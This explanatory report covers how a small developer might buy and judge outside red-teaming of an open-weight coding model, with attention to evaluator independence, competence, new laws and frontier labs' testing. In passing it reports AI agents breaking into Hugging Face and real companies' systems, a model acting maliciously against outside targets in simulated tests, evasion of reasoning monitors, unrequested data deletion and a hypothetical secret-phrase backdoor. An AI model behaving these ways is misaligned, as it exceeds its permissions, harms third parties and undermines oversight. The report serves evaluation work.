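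A week after the Reuters report on the talks, Anthropic announced terms for METR that partly address this problem. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and nearly the same internal access as its own risk staff. They can't see customer data, privileged communications with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance. If METR considers the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted.

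An evaluator may also hold back even when the developer has no veto over its report. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They said that apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But according to Reuters, they also said that when drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in. They deserve credit for disclosing this, because readers could not have detected it from the report.

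Employees who talk to evaluators may be at risk too. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and told CNBC that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The researchers' letter asks for protection from retaliation.

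Once Plover is public, any university group can test it and publish the results, but the vendor that the startup hired can't publish its own if it signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The startup has good reason to keep attacks that work secret, but no comparable reason to hide the overall success rate. It could let the vendor publish that figure with a short account of the method. The vendor should at least be free to issue a public correction if the startup misquotes the report.

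### Testers that sell the repair

A vendor that also sells guardrails or safety training, as Enkrypt AI and Gray Swan do, could gain from an alarming first report, because a frightened customer is more likely to buy them. After the sale, it would gain from a reassuring retest, because finding serious flaws again would show that its own product had failed.

The standard cautionary example of an auditor's conflict of interest is Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for selling it other services. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to protect this business. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, under which officially designated evaluators could not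 sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate.

Vendors reasonably reply that whoever broke Plover knows best how the attack works and can write better examples for retraining. Strictly separating testing from repair would also make a six-person startup hire and brief two firms, and the startup might skip the repair.

The startup could have one vendor find the flaws and help fix them, and a different evaluator do the final retest. If the vendor reports that its fix cut the attack success rate from 20 percent to 2 percent, but the second evaluator measures 11 percent with the same judge and number of attempts, the startup will know that the fix mainly stopped attacks the vendor had already tried.

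### Testers owned by a competitor

Promptfoo's new owner, OpenAI, sells coding models that compete with Plover. When OpenAI announced the purchase, it said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). OpenAI has no obvious reason to care about one small startup, but it could gradually improve the tests its own models pass or neglect support for competing models, and it might learn where those models are weak.

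OpenAI's promise to keep Promptfoo open source protects against hidden bias in the tests, since anyone can read the code or continue an older version independently. It does less to protect data, because Promptfoo runs on the user's machine but by default sends some work, such as writing attacks, to the company's servers. A startup can turn this off and use another model to write the attacks.

An ownership stake can drive customers away. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and also tests and ranks their models. Scale's chief executive left to lead AI work at Meta. Meta's stake carried no voting rights, and Scale said it remained independent and would not share customers' data with Meta. Soon afterward, the press reported that Google planned to end its work with Scale. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but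 said it had begun doing so before the deal.

Google could take its future business elsewhere, but a customer can't take back what a vendor has already learned. A startup that gives a vendor an unreleased model and receives a list of its weaknesses should therefore have a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of any sale of its company and to delete the startup's data before the sale if the startup asks.

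Testing by a competitor can be useful when it is done openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues count among the encouraging developments in the field. A competitor has a strong incentive to look for flaws, but it may soften its report if its own model will be tested next, so these exchanges work best when both sides publish their findings.

### Unequal terms on a free platform

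Conflicts can arise even when the developer pays nothing. Chatbot Arena, a public site unrelated to Gray Swan's Arena, lets visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers like to advertise the resulting ranking. It measures people's preferences, not safety, but a safety ranking could have the same problems.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena. It found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores can raise the published result even if the versions are equally good, because luck affects every score. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17 points.

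The large companies also got more data from the site, which could help them train models to please its voters. By the study's estimates, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. The site also quietly stopped showing many models, open ones more often than closed ones.

The platform replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, that it had published this policy a year earlier, and that a company that submitted more versions was not treating others unfairly. It argued that new votes after release would correct a lucky score, and it disputed several of the study's figures, including those on open models. It agreed to look at how it chose which models to show. The researchers behind the study also had a conflict of interest, since several worked at Cohere, whose models the platform ranks.

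The reply is only partly convincing, because a rule that lets everyone submit 27 versions mainly helps companies that can afford to make that many. Plover's startup might have two. A fairer rule would limit the number of private tests or require all scores to be published, and the startup could ask any free leaderboard whether it does either.

### Would an ordinary contract meet AEF-1?

Evaluators have tried to turn their complaints into a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 (Stosz et al., 2025), which sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the forum's founders include METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND and a Princeton University group, and that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. None of the founders is a commercial red-teaming vendor of the kind the startup would hire.

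The standard covers access, independence and transparency. Adan and colleagues summarize it as requiring that an evaluator at least be able to send any queries it likes, and ideally have access to the model's internals. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. Kalkar and colleagues add that people should take no part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the evaluated company.

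The table compares these conditions with an invented but ordinary contract, in which the startup buys ten days of testing from a security consultancy.

| AEF-1 condition | The startup's contract | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended queries, ideally access to internals | The vendor gets Plover's weights | Yes |
| Enough computing power to explore | 350 hours on a rented server | Probably |
| Enough time | Ten days, because that is what the startup can afford | Doubtful |
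| Evaluator controls scope and methods | The startup chooses the hazard and approves the definition of a failure | No |
| Evaluator controls how results are presented | The startup can edit the report before anyone else sees it | No |
| No tester with shares in the startup | The contract doesn't mention shares | Unknown |
| Methods are open to scrutiny | The whole report is confidential | No |

The startup gives the evaluator its model weights but keeps control over everything else. This is almost the reverse of the usual arrangement at frontier AI developers, where Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only black-box access.

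The startup could meet most of the missing conditions without spending more. Under the contract, the vendor would choose the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge, and could publish its method and overall results without the working attacks. The startup could correct factual errors but not conclusions, and every tester would have to declare any shares.

Scope is harder to leave to the vendor, because a startup with $25,000 can't also pay for a nerve gas investigation if the vendor decides to add one. It seems fair for the startup to choose the question as long as the vendor controls how to answer it and the report lists what nobody tested. A strict reader of AEF-1 might still not consider this an independent evaluation, and the startup would do better to advertise "a paid test of malware refusals" than to argue that the evaluation is independent.

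### Is a small customer's test more independent?

A vendor has little to lose by offending Plover's startup. An order of $17,550 is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a vendor that earns $9 million a year, and the startup may never place another. A frontier laboratory, by contrast, can offer years of work and a famous name for the vendor's website. Small customers also have no legal department to dispute a report's wording.

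Linda DeAngelo made a related argument about accountants in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). An auditor with many clients has more to lose if someone catches it helping one of them to mislead the public. A simple version of the calculation is that leniency pays if

G > q × L

where G is the profit from keeping this customer happy, q is the chance that someone exposes the lenient report, and L is the profit the vendor would then lose from its other customers. Suppose L is $1 million. If the startup's future orders are worth $5,000 in profit, leniency pays only if the chance of exposure is below 0.5 percent. For a laboratory whose orders are worth $500,000, it pays at any chance below 50 percent.

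The formula also supports the best argument on the other side. Thousands of people attack a new frontier model in its first week, so they may soon expose a badly wrong report on it. But perhaps nobody will ever check a report on Plover, and the chance of exposure could easily be below 0.5 percent. A small vendor with few other customers also has less to lose, and might depend on founders recommending it to one another.

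Carelessness may be a bigger danger to the startup than deliberate leniency. A vendor can give a minor customer its least experienced staff, run the standard software and fill in a template. The startup may not notice poor work, because it bought the test for expertise it lacked. A vendor that expects nobody to check its work has much less reason to take care than the auditors in Gujarat, who knew that an engineer might repeat any of their measurements.

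A small customer's vendor is probably under less pressure to flatter the model but more likely to test it superficially. The startup can reduce the risk of a superficial test because Plover's weights will be public. If it tells the vendor at the start that it will publish the settings, the judge, the number of attempts and a digital fingerprint of the tested file, the vendor will know that anyone who downloads the model could try to repeat the test. Few would bother, but the vendor wouldn't know in advance which reports would be checked.

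## Who checks that an evaluator is competent?

Usually only the customer checks whether an evaluator is competent. Accountants have to pass exams and can lose their licenses, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there are no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators yet. This means anyone can run Promptfoo on Plover and call the result an expert assessment. AEF-1 sets conditions for an evaluator's access and independence but doesn't test its skill.

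AI evaluators lack the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories take, in which an organizer gives each laboratory a sample whose correct result the organizer already knows. Kalkar and colleagues propose such tests for AI evaluators, preferably hidden among routine jobs so that the evaluators don't know which job is the test. For example, an organizer could train a model to comply with 20 particular kinds of malware request, then count how many each evaluator finds.

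Passing would show that a vendor applies its method well, but not that the method suits the question. A vendor could run single-prompt tests flawlessly and still learn nothing about how Plover behaves in a long conversation. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate studies of what each method can measure.

In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. An impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't show that its owner has ever tested anything. Large companies call one of a few recognized names. Brown and Fathom both have an interest in official schemes. Brown sells audits, and Fathom sponsored California's new law on verification bodies, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. But they are probably right about the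 problem, and a six-person startup can't rely on the big companies' contacts.

### What a buyer can inspect

The startup can ask each vendor for a written description of its methods and a past report with the client's name and the working attacks removed. A vendor that has only a sales brochure to show may have little experience, or its clients may forbid it to share anything, and the startup can't easily tell which.

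The startup should also ask who will do the testing, because an evaluator's founder may have written a famous research paper but never work on Plover. Papers, software and accepted bug reports all help to show what a tester can do, if they concern the relevant hazard. The contract can name the testers and require the startup's consent to any replacement.

Repeatability is easy to check once the results arrive. The vendor could rerun 100 of its prompts on the same file with the same settings. If 12 succeeded the first time and 9 the second, chance would explain the difference. If 30 succeeded the second time, something about the test probably changed.

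A startup that has already tested its own model can also give the vendor a small proficiency test. Suppose the engineer has found ten kinds of flaw in Plover and doesn't tell the vendor what they are. The vendor then finds 21 kinds, including seven of the engineer's ten. If the vendor also finds about 70 percent of all the kinds there are, the total is roughly 21/0.7, or 30. The engineer and the vendor have found 24 between them (10 + 21 − 7), so about six remain undiscovered.

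A startup can test a vendor by having an engineer list ten known flaws, withholding the list, and counting how many of them the vendor finds. A vendor that finds only two should be able to explain why it missed the rest. The overlap also gives an estimate of the total number of flaws, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many appear in a second catch. The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because the engineer and the vendor will both tend to find the easy flaws, and a sample of ten makes the estimate imprecise. The startup also pays the vendor to rediscover flaws it already knows about.

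A vendor may hold Plover's unreleased weights, working attacks on the model and perhaps a copy retrained not to refuse requests. To check that the vendor handles these securely, Plover should ask who can open the files and when the vendor will delete them. For a coding model, Plover should also ask where the vendor runs the code it writes.

An evaluator's reputation is not enough to show that it runs tests safely. Irregular, which measures models' hacking ability, is one of the best-known specialist evaluators, yet in 2026 models it was testing reached real companies' systems. A hacking evaluation gives a model practice targets to attack, so isolating those targets from the internet is as much a part of the test as scoring the results. If the isolation fails, the test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

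The incidents show that a buyer needs to ask about the test setup even when the evaluator's expertise is not in doubt. They don't show that Irregular's measurements were wrong, or that a less famous firm would have been safer. Plover is much weaker than a frontier model, but the startup should still ask whether the test machines can reach the internet, who has tried to get out of them, and who would stop the test if a model got out. It should also ask who would pay for any damage. Fathom describes liability in this field as almost entirely unresolved, and Brown would like evaluators to have specialized insurance.

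### A checklist from government institutes

A buyer can also compare a vendor's method with official guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in July 2026, is the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The document is meant for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers.

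Under the guidance, evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They then check that the test fits that purpose, that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

Next they divide the questions into three separate sets. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80 percent to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. According to the guidance, tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes.

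These percentages are a rule of thumb, and they would suit the startup badly because only about 25 of its 100 programs with security holes would remain for the final test. If Plover found 34 percent of the holes, the margin of error would be plus or minus about 19 percentage points, far too wide to tell whether its true rate is above the release threshold of 30 percent. With 400 programs in the final set, the margin would be about 5 points. According to the guidance, the absolute size of a set usually matters more than its share, so a competent vendor would ask for more programs before starting.

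During the test, evaluators should start with small trial runs, put each question to the model several times, and log all of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. They should record the model version and all settings, and report the uncertainty in the result. They should also read some transcripts, because a model may score well by finding the answers online or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

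With open-weight models in particular, an evaluator that hosts the model itself can unknowingly run it badly, for instance by compressing it too much or formatting the prompts incorrectly. The guidance recommends first checking that the model roughly matches its developer's published scores. Otherwise an evaluator might report that Plover is bad at finding security holes when the problem is the evaluator's server.

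The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, so it would help the startup judge a vendor's capability evaluation but not an attempt to get ransomware out of Plover. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance. Nobody certifies that an evaluator follows the current guidance, which doesn't specify which steps matter most to an evaluator with little money. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute recommends deciding what results would change the next step, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

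### Laws in three American states

California, Connecticut and Illinois all passed laws on outside AI auditors in 2026. None of them requires Plover's startup to hire one.

California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider their technical staff and how they handle conflicts of interest. An IVO may take a normal fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Possible grounds include security lapses and misleading applications.

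This law may help small developers most by producing a list of evaluators whose claims someone has examined. It also makes an audit under a recognized standard relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. That could help a startup that chose to pay for an audit.

BSA, which represents software companies, called a state framework for IVOs premature. Late amendments had removed a plan for the state to set minimum safety standards, so California will choose evaluators without having decided how safe a model should be. Kalkar and colleagues would instead introduce the requirements for designation in stages. An agency can already check expertise and conflicts of interest, and it can require particular methods once researchers have validated them. This seems reasonable as long as buyers understand that an early designation is weak evidence of how many flaws a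 firm would find.

AB 1405, a companion law, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An ordinary test of Plover's malware refusals would probably fall outside it, so the vendor would not need to register.

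Auditors will supply most of the registry's contents, including a description of their services in up to 500 words and the basis for any claims about accuracy. They don't have to pass an exam. The law requires them to assign competent staff, and the state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry, but these steps will usually come after a customer has received a bad audit. Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and a hurried buyer could mistake it for a mark of quality. The registry must carry a statement that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it.

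The startup could copy several of the law's rules into its own contract now. An auditor's report must describe its limits, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess. The auditor must also keep its evidence for ten years and can't audit its own work. That last rule would stop a vendor that retrained Plover from also evaluating whether the retraining worked.

Connecticut is trying something more like certification. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes a four-year pilot in which companies can earn seals of approval. The bill would let the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification bodies to check whether companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an analysis the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) prepared before final passage. The pilot starts on July 1, 2027, according to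 BABL AI.

Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can get some support for their case in civil lawsuits, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A startup with customers in Connecticut might want that for its chat site. But the pilot evaluates AI systems in relation to state law, so a startup would learn little from a seal about what someone could do with Plover's weights. Sources disagree about which act contains the pilot. Kalkar and colleagues cite HB 5222, as does Fathom, while BABL AI cites Public Act 26-15, which began as SB 5, so a company that wants to apply should check with the department.

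Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits, and only for large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the yearly audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit terms. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

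The law depends on a profession that is still forming. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the field had about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise. Small developers have no duties under the audit rule, but it could raise the prices they and others pay for evaluations, because frontier companies will need more of the few good evaluators in 2028. In the longer run, that demand could lead more people to train as evaluators.

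### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. If Plover has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 6.3 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold.

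Developers that sign the chapter agree to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own. A developer may use only its own evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified external one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

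The code describes qualified evaluators as people with expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, but it doesn't provide a license or an exam to prove any of this. It does set requirements for the tests. According to the international network's guidance, evaluations must demonstrate internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the result holds in real use) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result).

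Small and medium-sized companies that sign can ask the EU's AI Office for support or resources to meet the evaluation requirements. This could matter to a small company that trains an unusually large model, but it doesn't give Plover's startup a free test.

| Scheme | When it applies | What it means for Plover's startup |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | No duty; possible help in choosing an evaluator |
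| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | No duty; some public information about auditors |
| Connecticut pilot | July 2027 | No duty; possible seal for a product |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Untouched, except perhaps through higher prices |
| EU code, safety chapter | Models with systemic risk | Untouched at Plover's size |

### Certificates a vendor may show

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to manage its AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found these in order. Suppose Plover still complies with 40 of 500 malware requests. The startup could record the result, assign someone to deal with it, accept the remaining risk through its normal procedure, and qualify for the certificate anyway.

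ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. A firm that meets it should know how to examine a company's procedures, but may never have tried to jailbreak a model. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people use "AI audit" for such different activities that the term has become almost impossible to interpret.

ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, is closer to what the startup needs because it deals with competence in carrying out tests. But accreditation under it covers only particular methods. Being accredited to measure electrical safety doesn't show that a laboratory can test a model with malware prompts, so a buyer should ask to see the list of accredited methods.

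AIUC-1 is a commercial certificate that involves testing an AI system's behavior. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines standards for AI agents with insurance, introduced it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. Auditors review a company's safeguards and procedures, and testers try to make its agent fail, for example by using jailbreaks and prompt injection or by getting it to invent answers or leak private data.

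The certificate's link with insurance may be an advantage, because an insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes damage has a reason to want strict tests. But a company that sells certificates also gains when more customers pass, and outsiders would need claims data to know which incentive is stronger.

AIUC-1 is for agents that businesses deploy. The startup could consider AIUC-1 if it turned its chat site into an agent that edits customers' code. The certificate would cover only that agent, so the startup should not display it on the page where people download Plover's weights.

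## Is a purchased test comparable to a frontier laboratory's own testing?

A purchased test is usually not comparable to a frontier laboratory's own testing, even if the vendor is competent. A frontier laboratory's staff start testing a model while they are still training it, fix some of what they find, and test it again. The startup behind Plover would be buying ten days of testing on a finished model. But outsiders may find the purchased test easier to check, because anyone can download Plover and repeat the test, while much of a laboratory's evidence stays secret.

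### What laboratories test in-house

AI companies describe their tests in the system cards they publish alongside their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September, give a good idea of the work involved.

At a frontier laboratory, testing begins during training. OpenAI measured how well Astra could control its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. That is a problem because OpenAI monitors the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but it can compare versions from different points in training. A vendor that sees only the finished Plover can report a problem but can't tell when in training it started.

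Both laboratories also test their models without the usual protections. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters used in the public product. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the model couldn't pass just by having learned that program's methods. In longer conversations, Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt up to a set number. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 plan and run a simulated influence campaign, to see what the model could do with less safety training.

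Frontier laboratories test for many more hazards than a startup could afford to. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI research, child safety, mental health and elections, among other subjects. It also reported that Opus 5.5 handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. If retraining led Plover to refuse to write ransomware but made it more likely to write stalking software, a vendor hired to test only for ransomware would report an improvement.

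Frontier laboratories can also look for rare failures. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions and simulated how Astra would have handled them. Its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a vendor that ran 300 similar tasks would have about an 83 percent chance of seeing no serious case. The startup could build a much smaller version of this test from its chat site's records, if its users agreed.

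When OpenAI's testers find a jailbreak, they keep it and try it again on later models. For Astra they also ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of a frontier laboratory's own tests can delay a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before it can be used internally. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules.

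A laboratory with a closed model has options besides releasing it or holding it back. Anthropic temporarily made the hacking filters on Opus 5.5 more cautious while it worked on reducing false alarms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only Fable is for general use. Plover's startup could do something similar on its chat site, but if the weights test badly, it can only retrain the model, keep the weights private or publish them anyway.

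### Outside testers play a supporting role

Frontier laboratories' outside tests can be as short as the startup's. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It did not check whether the model met the thresholds in Anthropic's policies or had any particular alignment properties. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days. Such narrow tests can still be useful because they add to months of work by the laboratory's own staff.

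The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes three roles for outside testers. They can confirm the developer's work, for example by repeating its tests or checking that its evidence supports its conclusions. They can strengthen the evidence by testing the model with their own methods. Or they can provide expertise or staff the developer lacks. The forum says outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it.

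Tests of Astra show why a different method can matter. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking puzzles and planted an easier, off-limits target nearby. Astra never attacked that target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4 percent of the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then simulated hard hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra acted maliciously against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, including attempts to slip harmful code into other people's open-source projects. It did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly.

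AISI's result doesn't prove that Astra would attack real projects, because the model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's puzzle test would have had less reason to worry about the model.

A small developer often gets only the vendor's supplementary test and may have done little testing of its own. If nobody at Plover's startup has tested the model, the vendor's ten days of testing are the entire assessment, with no earlier results to confirm and no second method for comparison.

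The startup can get some of the other two benefits without a bigger budget. Its engineer could run the test with 100 insecure programs, and the vendor could then repeat it on the same file. The Frontier Model Forum says testers usually choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The retrained version of Plover that found 34 holes, just above the startup's limit of 30, would be an obvious choice. The vendor should also spend some time attacking Plover in its own way before it sees the engineer's methods, because otherwise it may copy the engineer's assumptions.

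### Where a purchased package falls on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier company can support. Auditors at the lower levels mainly reach conclusions about a particular system, while those at higher levels examine more of the company and rely less on what it tells them.

| Level | What auditors need | What the audit can support | Status |
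|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some nonpublic information, with heavy reliance on the company | Mainly conclusions about one system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Broader conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a wider view of systems and procedures | Greater confidence in company-wide conclusions | Not yet feasible |
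| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect serious deception | A conclusion that the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The top level is hard to reach because a developer could deliberately hide dangerous behavior. For example, a dishonest developer could train a model to write ransomware only after the user types a secret phrase. Ten days of prompting would almost certainly miss this behavior, and even an auditor with access to the weights might not know what to look for. Ruling out this kind of deception would require much better evidence about how the developer trained the model.

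Brundage and colleagues don't place commercial red-teaming packages on their scale, but a typical one for Plover probably falls below AAL-1. A red-teaming vendor attacks the model but usually doesn't check, as an auditor would, whether the startup has told the truth about its training data or followed its release policy. The startup also hires the vendor and chooses which hazard to test.

Even full access to the weights wouldn't raise the package to AAL-2, because AAL-2 also covers the company.

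However, a six-person company is easy to examine. An auditor could interview everyone in a day, then spend another day reading the test logs and checking that the file to be released is the one that was tested. This might bring the assessment close to AAL-1 for a narrow claim about how the startup tested Plover for malware, though a paid vendor still wouldn't be independent.

The table compares a frontier laboratory's own testing with an ordinary ten-day package.

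| | Frontier laboratory's own testing | Typical package for Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, training records, unfinished versions and versions without safeguards | The finished weights, or just a way to send prompts |
| Time | From training until after release | Ten days |
| Repetition after fixes | Old attacks again, plus new ones | One retest, if the contract includes it |
| Specialist knowledge | Teams or advisers for several hazards | Usually one hazard |
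| Tests of modified weights | Helpful-only versions, and sometimes further retraining | None unless the startup asks |
| Independence | None | Partial, since the startup chooses and pays the vendor |
| Influence on release | Some tests can block a model, but the company makes the rules | Only what the startup agrees to beforehand |

The largest gaps are in time and repetition. The startup can narrow the gap on modified weights by having its engineer retrain Plover for the vendor, and the gap on release decisions by keeping to its threshold. Both steps cost much less than narrowing the gaps in time and repetition.

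### Is the problem that the test ends with a report?

A frontier laboratory's own testers still work there after they report a flaw, so they can ask for a fix, try to break it, and reuse the attack to test the next model. A vendor usually sends its report and starts on another client's model, so a purchased test can leave a developer with known flaws it hasn't fixed.

The standard ten-day package deserves criticism for leaving no time to retest, but a contract that reserves some of those days for a retest would solve much of the problem. Having an engineer free to make repairs matters just as much. A developer is better off buying five days of testing and spending a week on retraining than buying ten days of testing when nobody is free to fix the problems found.

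Part of a laboratory's routine doesn't work for open weights, whoever does the testing. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehavior whenever outside customers use it with software tools, and can adjust the safeguards if it finds a new problem. The startup can't do either for downloaded copies of Plover, so it needs to finish as much repair and retesting as possible before publishing the weights.

Open weights also have an advantage here. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want continuous checks instead of "stale PDFs". The file that Plover's users downloaded doesn't change unless somebody alters it, so an accurate result for that file stays accurate for the attacks in the test. But those attacks become outdated, so the startup could try new ones on the same file every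 six months and post the results on its download page. The new results would help a company decide whether to keep using Plover.

### Does a weaker model need as much testing?

Small developers can reasonably argue that frontier-level testing is unnecessary when their model adds little to what people can already download. Brundage and colleagues aim their audits at general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, a group that excludes Plover. The Frontier Model Forum also bases the choice of outside tests partly on how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, and suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from that level.

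Anthropic uses similar reasoning for its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise notes that more capable Claude models already exist.

But Anthropic had itself tested the models it used for comparison, and it still tested the new ones. Plover's nearest rival might be an open model that nobody has tested for hacking ability. If so, the startup would have to test the rival too, and the claim that Plover adds little would depend on that test.

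Another weakness of the argument, which Wallace and colleagues pointed out, is that small additions can build up. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, similarly warn that standards could weaken across the industry when companies measure risk against their competitors. Say the best open model of Plover's size finds 31 of the 100 security holes, and each of the next five releases finds three more than the last. The fifth of these releases then finds 46, almost 50% more than the original model.

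A developer also can't excuse every kind of failure by showing that its model is no more capable than others. Plover might be no better than its rival at finding security holes but much easier to prompt into writing ransomware. The developer of an image model that produces sexual images of children has a serious problem even if every other model does the same.

The argument does justify dropping some frontier tests. Plover's startup has little reason to pay to find out whether its model could secretly sabotage AI safety research. It still needs to measure what a retrained Plover can do, because that would show whether the model really adds so little.

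### Are laboratories a good standard?

Frontier laboratories assess their own work, and the rules they set for themselves are often vague. In a study at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, which buys red-teaming from Alice, scored lowest, at 8 percent.

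Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could overrule a decision. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54 percent, so higher scores were possible with existing practices.

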